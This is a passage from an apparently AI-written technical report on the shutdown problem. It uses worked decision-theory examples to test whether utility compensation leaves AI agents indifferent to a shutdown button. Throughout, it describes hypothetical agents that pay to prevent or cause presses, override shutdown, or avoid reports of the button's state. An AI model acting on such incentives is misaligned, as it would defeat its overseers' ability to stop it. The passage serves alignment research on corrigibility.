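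*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that violations of the axiom are widespread in experiments, but less systematic when people see a mixture as a gamble in two stages. The button also presents its mixture in two stages, so an agent that treated the stages as people do might depart from neutrality less systematically than agent B.

Several theories keep betweenness and give up independence. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, sets out the two best known. Weighted utility, which Chew proposed in 1983, gives each outcome x a weight m(x) as well as a utility u(x), and values a lottery at

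V = Σ m(x) · u(x) · p(x) / Σ m(x) · p(x)

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. Disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, can be written with the same expression, but the weights depend on V, the value of the lottery. Outcomes worse than V are disappointments and have weight 1 + β, while outcomes better than V have weight 1. V therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and one has to solve for it.

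Suppose an agent with weighted utility has linear u and puts a weight of 3 on the outcome 0 and a weight of 1 on the outcomes 25 and 100. It values the coin toss between 100 and 0 at 50/(0.5 + 1.5) = 25, so a payment of 25 makes the branches equal. If the button is pressed with probability q, the agent values the whole gamble at (50 − 25q)/(2 − q), which is 25 for every q. An agent with Gul's preferences and β = 2 gets the same result, because it treats the 0 as a disappointment and gives it a weight of 3. Both agents satisfy the requirement that agent B failed.

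### When something else might happen

The agent is indifferent between the two branches only when it faces them and nothing else. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent's project succeeds early and yields 100 before the button can matter. If a press is certain in the remaining cases, the agent gets 100 or 25 with equal chance. If a press is impossible, it gets 100 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25. Under weighted utility, the first gamble is worth (50 + 12.5)/1 = 62.5 and the second is worth 75/(0.75 + 0.75) = 50. The agent would therefore give up some value to ensure the press, although it finds the pressed and unpressed branches equally good.

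If the even chance is of early failure with a payoff of 0, the preference reverses. The table compares the two theories.

| What the agent faces | Press certain | Press impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The two branches alone, either theory | 25 | 25 |
| An even chance of 100 first, weighted utility | 62.5 | 50 |
| An even chance of 100 first, disappointment aversion | 43.75 | 50 |
| An even chance of 0 first, either theory | 6.25 | 10 |

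When early success is possible, the two agents try to change the probability of the button press in opposite directions. For the agent with Gul's preferences, a payment of 25 is a disappointment when there is an even chance of 100, so it gets a weight of 3, while under weighted utility its weight stays at 1. A designer who tested both agents on the original example would find no difference between them and would not know in which direction either would try to change the probability in a richer example.

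Lin explains this geometrically. If one draws lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle, betweenness makes every indifference curve a straight line. The two branches lie on one such line, and changing q only moves the agent's lottery along it. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both branches moves them off that line and closer together, but the line through them stays parallel to the original. Under expected utility, all indifference lines are parallel, so the shifted points again share one. Betweenness alone allows the lines to have different slopes, so the shifted points may lie on different lines.

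No theory in between avoids the problem. Segal considers an axiom much weaker than independence: if F and G are equally good, then for any third lottery there is at least one proportion in which mixing it with F is as good as mixing it with G. With the same assumptions as before, this axiom implies full independence. So for any agent of this kind that departs from expected utility, however slightly, there are two equally good lotteries that stop being equally good when mixed with some third lottery, whatever the proportion. Whether that matters in practice depends on how often such lotteries come up and how large the difference is. But an agent in the world nearly always faces possibilities beyond the two branches, so designers cannot expect the two-branch case to be normal.

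### Thornley's First Theorem

Before he worked on risk-averse AIs, Thornley looked for the exact conditions under which an agent will interfere with its shutdown button (*The shutdown problem*, 2024). Soares and colleagues had shown that expected-utility maximizers often have incentives to interfere. Thornley wanted a result for a wider class of agents, so that researchers could take each condition and ask whether they could train a useful agent to violate it.

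His First Theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers the press probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. These actions affect the press probability and nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out the lottery that each action gives.
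- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care, for its own sake, which of the three actions it took.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if two lotteries differ "only insofar as probability mass is shifted between indifferent sublotteries," the agent finds them equally good.
- Transitivity, which is also one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
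- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

A sublottery is part of a lottery, with its probabilities scaled up to add to one. In Thornley's example, an agent that finds X and Y equally good must be indifferent between getting X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and getting them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

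An agent that satisfies all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, and to cause a press if it prefers the pressed lottery. In outline, Backward Induction makes each action a mixture of the two lotteries, and Better Chances makes the agent choose the mixture that gives its preferred lottery the highest probability. The condition about shifted probability has a smaller role, which is to let Thornley treat the pressed lottery after an attempt to prevent a press as equally good as the pressed lottery after leaving the button alone. The two differ slightly because the agent acted differently.

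The theorem does not cover an agent that finds the pressed and unpressed lotteries equally good, which is what compensation is meant to produce. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why such ties are rare without compensation. Suppose an agent with complete preferences discovers 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most 6. Thornley regards Armstrong's correcting term as a way around this, because the term adjusts to keep the agent indifferent and so violates Option Set Independence. He thinks the approach shows some promise but points to the defects that Soares and colleagues found.

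For a compensated agent, the condition about shifted probability makes equal branches sufficient for indifference. If the pressed and unpressed lotteries are equally good, then preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone differ only in how they spread probability over equally good lotteries. An agent that satisfies the condition is indifferent among these three options. In Thornley's theorem, the same condition helps to prove that an agent will interfere.

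For an agent with complete, continuous preferences that prefers more money to less, the condition is hardly weaker than independence, though Thorstad (2026) calls it "a weakened independence axiom" in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If probability can shift entirely from one of two equally good lotteries to the other, as it does in Thornley's proof, the condition implies Segal's weak axiom and therefore independence. Agent A satisfies the condition, but agents with weighted utility or disappointment aversion violate it when a third prospect is present. For example, if X is a sure 25, Y is the coin toss and Z is a sure 100, the agent with weighted utility values Thornley's first mixture at about 51.8 and his second at 56.25.

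Thorstad does not contest this condition, but he objects that the theorem has little bearing on an agent whose operators have asked it to shut down. The agent might take the request as evidence that continuing would end badly, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to having defied them. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence that AIs will resist shutdown, but it doesn't help a designer whose agent has equal branches and still cares about q, because that problem arises before anyone has made a request.

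An agent can violate the condition and still interfere with the button, as Thornley suspects. The agent with weighted utility is an example if it gives the same utility and weight to outcomes that differ only in whether it tampered with the button. The step in the proof that uses the condition then still holds for it, and it satisfies Better Chances because its preferences satisfy betweenness. It therefore interferes whenever it strictly prefers one branch to the other, as in the theorem.

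Agent B also violates Better Chances, which Thornley calls "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty." That seems too strong. Agent B always prefers a higher chance of 100 to a lower one when the alternative is 0, and Buchak and others defend preferences like agent B's as rational. It violates the condition only because the condition also applies when X and Y are themselves lotteries. But the violation makes agent B harder to predict without making it safer. If shutdown is worth 26, agent B prefers the pressed branch, and under the theorem it would try to cause a press. Suppose the press probability is 0.3 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.5 if it tries to cause one. These options are worth 20.05, 22.85 and 19.25 respectively, so agent B tries to prevent a press even though it prefers the pressed branch.

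## Evaluation before and after the button is resolved

Agent B tries to influence the button because it collapses the press and the coin toss into one lottery, a step that decision theorists call reduction. Agent B could fold back instead, which means valuing the last stage first, replacing it by its certainty equivalent and working back to the present. An agent that satisfies independence gets the same answer either way. Agent B doesn't, and a payment of 25 makes it indifferent only if it folds back. (All figures for the button are again original to this report.)

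### Reduction and folding back

An agent B that folds back replaces each branch with its value of 25, so the button gives 25 with probability q and 25 with probability 1 − q. B therefore values the button at 25 for every q, whereas under reduction the value dips to 18.75 when q is one half.

*Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) separates two assumptions that expected utility combines, reduction and compound independence. Compound independence requires that replacing a second-stage lottery with an equally good one leaves the whole two-stage lottery equally good. If the pressed and unpressed branches are equally good, this assumption lets the designers swap one for the other at any q, as the original argument for indifference requires. Segal proves that the two assumptions, together with continuity, imply expected utility, so an agent like B can satisfy only one of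 them.

Either assumption alone is compatible with any preferences over single-stage lotteries, so designers can't learn from those lotteries whether their agent reduces or folds back. They could find out by offering it a choice between a sure 20 and a two-stage gamble, such as an even chance of 25 or the coin toss. Agent B takes the 20 if it reduces and the gamble if it folds back.

Folding back also deals with the problem of a third prospect. Suppose again that the agent has an even chance of early success, worth 100, before the button can matter. The agent replaces everything from the button onward with 25, then values an even chance of 100 or 25 at 43.75, whatever q is. Agents with weighted utility or disappointment aversion would also be indifferent to the button here if they folded back.

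But the value of continuing now depends on when the agent learns about its chance of success. Suppose that halfway through its project, agent B will learn whether that chance has risen to 75% or fallen to 25%, and that the two are equally likely. It would value continuing at 56.25 after good news and 6.25 after bad news. Folding these values back gives 6.25 + 0.25 · 50 = 18.75, so a payment of 25 is too high and the agent wants somebody to press the button. It would also give up to 6.25 to avoid the progress report. Designers would have to know when the agent will get news as well as the odds, and adding a routine check on its work could make a correct payment wrong.

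An agent that folds back also can't apply a single theory throughout. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, found that an agent can depart from expected utility in at most one stage if the same family of theories, rank-dependent or betweenness, is to describe both its stage-by-stage valuations and its valuation of the whole plan. Agents with a set of possible probability distributions can avoid this limit. Other agents could stay within it by using expected utility for the button and weighting probabilities only in what follows. With both branches worth 25, such an agent would be indifferent at every q.

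### Choices after the press

The agent may still have a choice after it learns the button's state. Suppose the press probability is 0.5 and agent B uses reduction. After a press, B can override the shutdown at a cost of 1. If it does, it gives up the payment of 25 and takes the coin toss.

Before the button is resolved, a plan to accept shutdown is worth 18.75. A plan to override it is worth about 24.4, because the agent faces the same coin toss whether or not the button is pressed, apart from a small penalty for overriding. After a press, an agent that considers only what can still happen values overriding at 24 and accepting at 25, so its preference switches from overriding to accepting.

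Economists first studied reversals like this in people whose tastes change. Lotito retells Peter Hammond's example of a potential addict in the review *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. This person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become addicted. But after starting, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts this and never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute chooser, who starts and then stops because that was the plan.

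A naive agent B plans to override a press, so it would pay up to about 5.6 for a tool that lets it do so, but it would not use the tool after a press. A sophisticated agent B knows this about itself and would pay nothing for the tool. It would pay up to about 5.6 for a device that overrides a press automatically, because the device would bind its later self. A resolute agent B does not need to bind itself. It overrides the press because it planned to, although it would refuse the same exchange if it were facing that choice for the first time.

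| Agent B | Pays for a manual override | Pays for an automatic override, if there is no manual one | After a press, with a manual override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Up to 5.6 | Up to 5.6 | Accepts shutdown |
| Sophisticated | Nothing | Up to 5.6 | Accepts shutdown |
| Resolute | Up to 5.6 | Up to 5.6 | Overrides it |
| Folds back | Nothing | Nothing | Accepts shutdown |

The sophisticated agent and the agent that folds back both reason backward, but the sophisticated agent does this only for its choices. After predicting that it will accept shutdown, it multiplies out the chances as before and gets 18.75. In McClennen's analysis, such an agent reduces ordinary gambles but distinguishes between a plan it has to carry out itself and one that a mechanism carries out from the start. This is why it values the automatic override.

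For the naive and sophisticated agents, a payment of 25 set in advance still balances once they know the button's state. They care whether the button is pressed only before they know. For the resolute agent, the payment doesn't balance even after a press, and no other fixed payment would solve the problem. Suppose the agent can override or cause a press for free, and the payment is c. Leaving the button alone is worth 6.25 + 0.5c, overriding any press is worth 25, and ensuring a press is worth c. The agent will leave presses alone only if c is at least 37.5, and will refrain from causing one only if c is at most 12.5. These two requirements conflict at every press probability between 0 and 1.

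People seem to be resolute more often than one might expect. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, Hey and Panaccione report an experiment on decisions about a sum of money. They classified most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive. But Segal cites evidence that people often violate reduction and seem to satisfy compound independence, which fits folding back better. How people decide may depend on the task, and we can't infer from either finding how an artificial agent would decide.

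### Exploitation and its critics

Anyone who makes the Allais choices must give up one of three principles, which Lotito lists as reduction, dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan one made) and consequentialism (choosing only by what can still happen). The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, the resolute chooser gives up consequentialism and the sophisticated chooser gives up part of reduction. Defenders of expected utility therefore argue that violating independence makes an agent worse off by its own standards.

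In McClennen's example, a person prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This person can enter a game with a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, or decline and take a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. A naive chooser enters, planning to gamble on the $2,500, but takes the sure $2,400 if the choice comes up. Entering therefore gives the naive chooser a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing, which is $1 less than declining in every case.

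A sophisticated chooser predicts this and declines the game. It avoids the sure loss, but it would have preferred the 33% chance of $2,500. A resolute chooser enters, gambles and gets the prospect it liked best at the start.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended resolute choosers. According to Lotito, he argued that a risk the agent has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed," and can still matter to what the agent wants now. One of his examples, retold in *Risk*, makes this plausible. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If she considered only what could still happen, she would want to toss again after every toss. She can stop after one toss because the child who lost has already had a fair chance.

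In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends an imaginary agent called Rhoda, who has the same weighting function as agent B. Buchak holds that both sophisticated and resolute choice can make sense of Rhoda's behavior over time. Rachael Briggs disagrees about sophisticated choice, and adds that Rhoda cannot simplify her decisions by valuing their parts separately, because the parts have no stable values. Buchak thinks Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, but accepts that her own theory has practical disadvantages.

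*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies more generally that an agent's choices over time don't show that it is irrational if it values prospects in their own right and not only for the outcomes they may bring. This seems right as a defense of Rhoda, but it does little to help the designers of a shutdown button, who need a stable value for the pressed branch to set the payment. The agent that overrides the press is the resolute one, which perhaps has the best claim to be rational.

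### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, gives another argument for independence. An expected-utility maximizer never loses by getting free information before it chooses, but Wakker shows that anyone who violates independence will sometimes prefer to decline it. Suppose someone prefers lottery G to lottery F, but prefers a mixture of F with a third lottery to the same mixture of G. If they will learn whether the third lottery is ruled out before they choose, they will take G whenever it is, which amounts to the mixture with G. If they have to choose without knowing, they will take F and get the mixture with F. They prefer that mixture, so they prefer not to know.

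Wakker says that the agents have no way to commit in advance to taking F after learning the truth, so his argument applies to sophisticated choosers but not to resolute ones. He also assumes that information changes nothing else, such as a person's needs or the effort of deciding. He admits that this may seem circular, because one can attribute any apparent violation of independence to such a change.

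*The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) shows that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. This limits the objection, but a report on the button's state is not perfect information for agent B, because it does not reveal the result of the coin toss.

Suppose the sophisticated agent B can decide whether to use the override either before or after it learns the button's state. If it decides beforehand, it sets the override to operate after any press, which is worth about 24.4. If it learns the state first, it accepts shutdown, and its prospects are worth only 18.75. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5.6 to avoid a free report of the button's state, or to hide that state from its later self. The informed agent is safer for its operators, so they would want to make sure that it sees the button before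 it can act and that it cannot arrange an override in advance.

A resolute agent has no reason to avoid the report, because it will override a press in either case. The agent that folds back also has no reason to avoid it, because it values both branches at 25 and never wants the override. It might still avoid progress reports on its own project.

### Risk measures in reinforcement learning

Designers of risk-averse reinforcement learning systems face the same choice between reduction and folding back. A static risk measure scores the total return once, as reduction does. A common example is conditional value at risk, the average return over a specified share of the worst cases. With a share of 80%, the coin toss between 100 and 0 is worth (0.5 · 0 + 0.3 · 100) / 0.8 = 37.5.

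A payment of 37.5 makes the branches equal, but the system still has an incentive to influence the button. At a press probability of 0.5, the gamble is worth about 29.7. This resembles agent B's problem because conditional value at risk is a rank-dependent valuation with linear utility.

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives the usual definition of time consistency: if one prospect is less risky than another in every state at the next stage, it should also be less risky now. Conditional value at risk of the total return fails this test. If the system can override a press at a cost of 1, accepting shutdown is better after a press (37.5 against 36.5) and makes no difference otherwise. Beforehand, the plan to override is still worth more, at about 36.9 against 29.7. (The entropic criterion avoids the problem, because it is expected utility in another form.)

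Time-consistent measures work backward from the last step. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) reports Andrzej Ruszczyński's proof that one can write a time-consistent measure as a series of one-step measures, each applied to the result of the next. Designers can also build a time-consistent measure from one-step measures. According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), nested measures can support recursions like the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it.

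This gives the designers the number they need for the compensation. Let ρ be a one-step measure, written so that higher is better, and set

C = ρ(U_N | unpressed) − ρ(U_S | pressed)

Standard measures of this kind rise by C if every outcome rises by C, so both branches now have the value ρ(U_N | unpressed). The measure for the button's own stage then applies to an amount that is the same whether or not anybody presses. The value of a sure amount is that amount, so the press probability drops out, as it did in the original proof. For the system in the example, the designers should add 37.5 to the reward at the button.

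Nested measures are typically hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes. They can also become more conservative when information arrives in more stages. With the progress report described earlier, the nested value of continuing falls from 37.5 to about 29.7, so the compensation has to fall too. A designer who changed how often the system observes its progress might have to recalculate the compensation.

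If the system maximizes the conditional value at risk of its total return, no single number gives the value of continuing after the button is resolved. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that static risk measures generally lack a Bellman recursion, because the decomposition this requires holds only for expectations and for measures based on the maximum. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a workaround for conditional value at risk, in which the fraction of worst cases being averaged changes with events.

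In the example, with a payment of 37.5 and a press probability of 0.5, the best 20% of cases all lie in the unpressed branch. To stay consistent with its original plan, a resolute agent must therefore count every case after a press, but only the worst 60% if nobody presses. It values the coin toss at 50 after a press and at about 16.7 without one. The payment is too low to make it accept a press, but high enough to make it want one when none has come.

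The original compensation of 50 does better here. When the press probability is at most 0.6, the excluded cases are all successes in the unpressed branch, and the system averages the rest. Its value stays at 37.5 throughout that range, so it has no reason to make small changes to the probability. But making a press certain would raise its value to 50, and it would give up as much as 12.5 to do that.

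## Ambiguity-averse agents and unknown probabilities

Every agent so far knew that continuing pays 100 or 0 with equal chance. A real agent would seldom know the odds of its own success so exactly, and it may not treat an unknown chance as if it were a chance of one half. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. An agent that dislikes ambiguity will accept less for shutting down, but whether the lower payment also makes it indifferent to the button depends on how it handles the unknown chance. (All figures for the button are again original to this report.)

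### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells one example, in which two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A has 50 of each color. The player knows nothing about the mix in urn B. The player names an urn and a color, and wins $100 by drawing a ball of that color from that urn. People tend to have no preference between the colors in either urn, but to prefer betting on urn A. If they were following probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each have less than an even chance in urn B, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

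A second example uses one urn. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, 2008), the urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. The table gives the prizes.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, because they know the chance of winning bets 1 and 4. But within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Someone who ignored that shared payoff, as independence requires, would choose black both times or red both times. The pattern resembles the Allais choices, but with unknown chances instead of known ones.

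### Two formulas for ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the player has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, or prior, and so considers a whole set of them, C. The player values each option by its expected utility under the least favorable prior in the set:

V = min over P in C of E_P[u]

If the player thinks that urn B could hold 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth $40, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. This theory is called maxmin expected utility because the player maximizes the minimum expected utility.

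The other leading theory is less extreme. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the agent a weight μ(π) for each distribution π that it thinks might be right. The agent works out the expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and then averages:

V = Σ μ(π) · φ(E_π[u])

In one example from Klibanoff and colleagues, a manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed. Each expert gives a different probability, and μ measures how much the manager trusts each one. If φ is concave, the manager dislikes the disagreement. If φ is linear, the manager averages the probabilities, weighted by μ, and maximizes expected utility. They show that maxmin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

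They also argue that their model, unlike a set of priors, separates what an agent believes from how it feels about ambiguity. A maxmin agent with a wide set of priors might be badly informed or merely cautious. Larry Epstein challenged this claim with thought experiments in 2010, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that they pose no difficulty for the model.

### A sure payment for a maxmin agent

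Suppose that a maxmin agent has linear utility and knows only that its chance of earning 100 if it continues is between 0.3 and 0.7. It then values continuing at 30. If its designers used the midpoint of the range as their single prior, they would set the compensation for shutdown at 50. With a probability q that the shutdown button is pressed, the agent would value its situation at 50q + 30(1 − q), or 30 + 20q. It would therefore give up any amount less than 20 to raise the probability of a press from 0 to 1.

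A sure payment of 30 makes the agent indifferent. Its value is then 30q + 30(1 − q) = 30 at every q, and q can itself be unknown. If p is the chance of success without a press, each prior gives the agent an expected payoff of

30q + 100p(1 − q)

This is never below 30, and it equals 30 when p = 0.3, whatever q is. The designers need to know the lower end of the agent's range for p, but nothing about q. With a payment of 50, q would matter. If the agent knew only that q lay between 0.2 and 0.8, it would assume q = 0.2 and value its situation at 34. It would give something up to raise the lower limit, but nothing to raise the upper one.

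The payment of 30 works because maxmin agents satisfy a weak form of independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call certainty independence. It says that an option f is better than an option g if and only if a mixture of f with a sure thing is better than the same mixture of g with that sure thing. Full independence would allow any third option in place of the sure thing. The button only mixes continuing with a sure 30, which is exactly as good as continuing, so certainty independence is enough for the original argument.

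Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that adding a constant to every outcome raises a maxmin agent's value by that constant. The compensation formula for one-step risk measures therefore works here too, with the minimum expectation as the measure. The compensation always gives the two branches equal value, but it makes the agent indifferent to q only under further conditions, which hold when the pressed branch's value is certain.

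Most people are less pessimistic than a maxmin agent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three possible events, one with a known chance of one third and two with unknown chances. Aversion to ambiguity was mild on average. A model that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases fitted better for 42.9% of the subjects, and a model with a single prior fitted better for 44.8%. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was just above one half, where the first model reduces to expected utility. With a weight of 0.55, continuing would be worth 0.55 · 30 + 0.45 · 70 = 48, so the designers' payment of 50 would be wrong by only 2. We can't infer from people's choices how cautious a language model would be.

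### Hedging against the button

The sure payment can't be replaced by just any prospect worth 30. Suppose the pressed branch pays 100 exactly when the task would have failed. This might happen by accident if an agent has an untested plan. Continuing may succeed when the plan is sound, while a shutdown utility function that rewards avoiding harm may give a high score when the plan is unsound. The chance of failure also lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the pressed branch is worth 30, the same as the unpressed branch.

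At q = 0.5 the agent's situation is worth 50. If the plan is sound, the agent gets 100 when nobody presses the button. If the plan is unsound, it gets 100 when somebody does. Either way its chance of getting 100 is one half, so the value does not depend on the unknown p. The table shows how the agent values its situation under each arrangement.

| Press probability | Sure payment of 50 | Sure payment of 30 | 100 if the task would have failed |
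|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

With the last arrangement, the agent would give up any amount less than 20 to have its operators toss a coin for the button. Gilboa and Schmeidler build this preference for mixtures into the theory. Under their axiom of uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They object to full independence partly because it ignores hedging.

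A maxmin agent gains from mixing only if the two branches do well under different priors. If the pressed branch depended on a second unknown chance, also between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent thought every combination of the two chances was possible, the worst case would be 0.3 for both. The agent's situation would then be worth 30 at every q.

### The dispute over randomization

The value of 50 depends on an assumption about order, which is easier to see with urn B. Before tossing a fair coin to choose a color, a player has an even chance of winning however many red balls there are, which seems to remove the ambiguity. After the toss, the player has to bet on the chosen color and faces an unknown urn again.

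Gilboa and Schmeidler define a mixture of f and g state by state. In each state, the agent gets the outcome of f with a known probability and the outcome of g otherwise, as if a coin were tossed after the state was settled. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that only this order gives a hedge. If the coin is tossed first, the agent always ends up with an ambiguous prospect. In their example, someone who knows little about the weather abroad could bet that Athens is at least 20°C or that Beijing is. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets provides no hedge and makes the payoff depend on two unfamiliar cities instead of one, so they expect people to dislike it. They also describe a counterpart of their model in which the agent likes randomization even when it comes first.

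Either order could describe the button. The agent's plan may already be sound or unsound before anybody goes near the button, which favors the hedge. But the agent learns whether somebody has pressed the button before it learns whether the plan is sound, and an agent that folds back from that point values its situation at 30. I don't see how to settle which order applies from the theory alone. Designers could avoid the question by making the payment a sure amount, because mixing with a sure amount only shrinks the differences between states and doesn't offset them. Akita and Nakamura therefore assume that the agent doesn't care about the order in that case.

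### Sure payments that fail

A sure payment is enough for a maxmin agent, but not for every ambiguity-averse agent. In the smooth model, suppose an agent thinks its chance of earning 100 is equally likely to be 0.16 or 0.64, so its expected payoff is either 16 or 64. With φ(x) = √x, continuing has a value of (4 + 8)/2 = 6. A sure payment of 36 has the same value, so it makes the branches equal.

If q = 0.5, the expected payoff is 26 in the bad case and 50 in the good one. The average of √26 and √50 is about 6.085, which corresponds to a sure payoff of about 37.0. The agent would therefore give up about 1 to keep its operators undecided about the press.

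Other concave functions would have the same effect. Let y be the expected payoff of continuing under a given distribution, and let x be the sure payment that makes the branches equal, so that φ(x) is the average of φ(y). If φ is strictly concave, then for every y other than x and every q between 0 and 1,

φ(qx + (1 − q)y) > qφ(x) + (1 − q)φ(y)

Averaging over the possible values of y turns the right-hand side into φ(x), so the mixture is worth more than either branch. The agent is indifferent to q only if φ is linear or the distributions all give the same expected payoff. In the example, the designers could keep the value at 36 by paying 32 + 4q, but they would then have to track the press probability, as they did for agent B. (As before, an agent that folds back from the press would value both branches at 36 and have no stake in q.)

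Variational preferences, which Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets beside the other two theories, replace the fixed set with a penalty c(P) for each prior:

V = min over P of { E_P[u] + c(P) }

The larger a prior's penalty, the less seriously the agent takes that prior. Maxmin is the case in which every prior has a penalty of zero or infinity. Suppose that a success chance of 0.5 has no penalty and a chance of 0.3 has a penalty of 10. The penalty rises evenly between these two chances and is infinite elsewhere. Continuing is then worth 30 + 10 = 40. With a payment of 40 and q = 0.5, the agent's situation is worth 45. The possibility of a press halves the stakes in the task but does not change the penalty, so the bad prior lowers the value less.

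Akita and Nakamura's own model has the opposite effect. Their agent can narrow its set of priors by thinking harder. Suppose that doing so narrows the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6 but lowers the agent's utility by 4. Continuing is then worth 40 − 4 = 36. With a payment of 36 and q = 0.5, thinking gives the agent 20 + 18 − 4 = 34, and not thinking gives it 33. The effort is partly wasted if somebody presses the button, so the agent would give up as much as 2 to have the matter settled before it thinks.

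| Theory | Sure payment that equalizes the branches | Value at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 30 | 30 |
| Smooth | 36 | 37.0 |
| Variational | 40 | 45 |
| Costly thinking | 36 | 34 |

As with caution about known risks, an agent's aversion to ambiguity doesn't reveal whether it wants the button left uncertain.

### Rectangular sets of priors

The hedging agent can also act against its earlier plans once it learns the button's state. At q = 0.5 it values its situation at 50. After it learns whether the button has been pressed, it updates each prior by Bayes' rule and values its situation at 30 in either case. It would therefore refuse an offer of 45 for its prospects beforehand but accept 40 afterwards, which always leaves it with 5 less than if it had taken the first offer. An agent that foresaw this would take the 45, or would give up as much as 10 to prevent itself from making the later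 sale.

A condition called rectangularity rules this out. A set of priors is rectangular, for a given order of news, if it contains every combination of its possible distributions for the next piece of news and for what follows each answer. The hedging agent's set is not rectangular because each of its priors uses the same p in both branches. A rectangular set would also contain a prior on which the plan is probably sound if somebody presses the button and probably unsound if nobody does. Under that prior, the agent has a 0.3 chance of 100 in both branches. With that prior in the set, the agent's situation is worth 30 from the start, so it has no reason to want a coin toss.

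In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) credit Sarin and Wakker, and Epstein and Schneider, with showing that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular. They propose treating the priors as the opinions of experts, and adding experts until the opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one.

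This repair can make a player consistent by removing a preference that the theory was meant to explain. Suppose that a player will learn whether the ball from the 120-ball urn is yellow. Under the original priors, the chance that it isn't yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance that a non-yellow ball is black. The enlarged set combines these freely, so it gives black a chance between 1/9 and 1, although the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. Bet 4 is now worth 0 and bet 3 is worth 3.33, so the player no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's choices.

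With a sure payment of 30, the maxmin agent doesn't need a rectangular set to treat the button consistently. Suppose it can override a press at a cost of 1 and that q = 0.5. After a press, accepting shutdown is worth 30 and overriding is worth 29. Beforehand, the plan to accept is worth 30 and the plan to override is worth 29.5. The agent therefore plans to accept and then does so, unlike agent B under reduction.

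Other news can still make the payment wrong. Suppose the agent knows it has an even chance of success and will get a progress report, but doesn't know whether the report is always right or always wrong. Continuing is worth 50 before the report. After a favorable or unfavorable report, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, so continuing is worth 0 and a payment of 50 would be far too high. With the smallest rectangular set, the agent would value continuing at 0 from the start, which keeps the payment stable but makes the agent absurdly cautious.

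### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism

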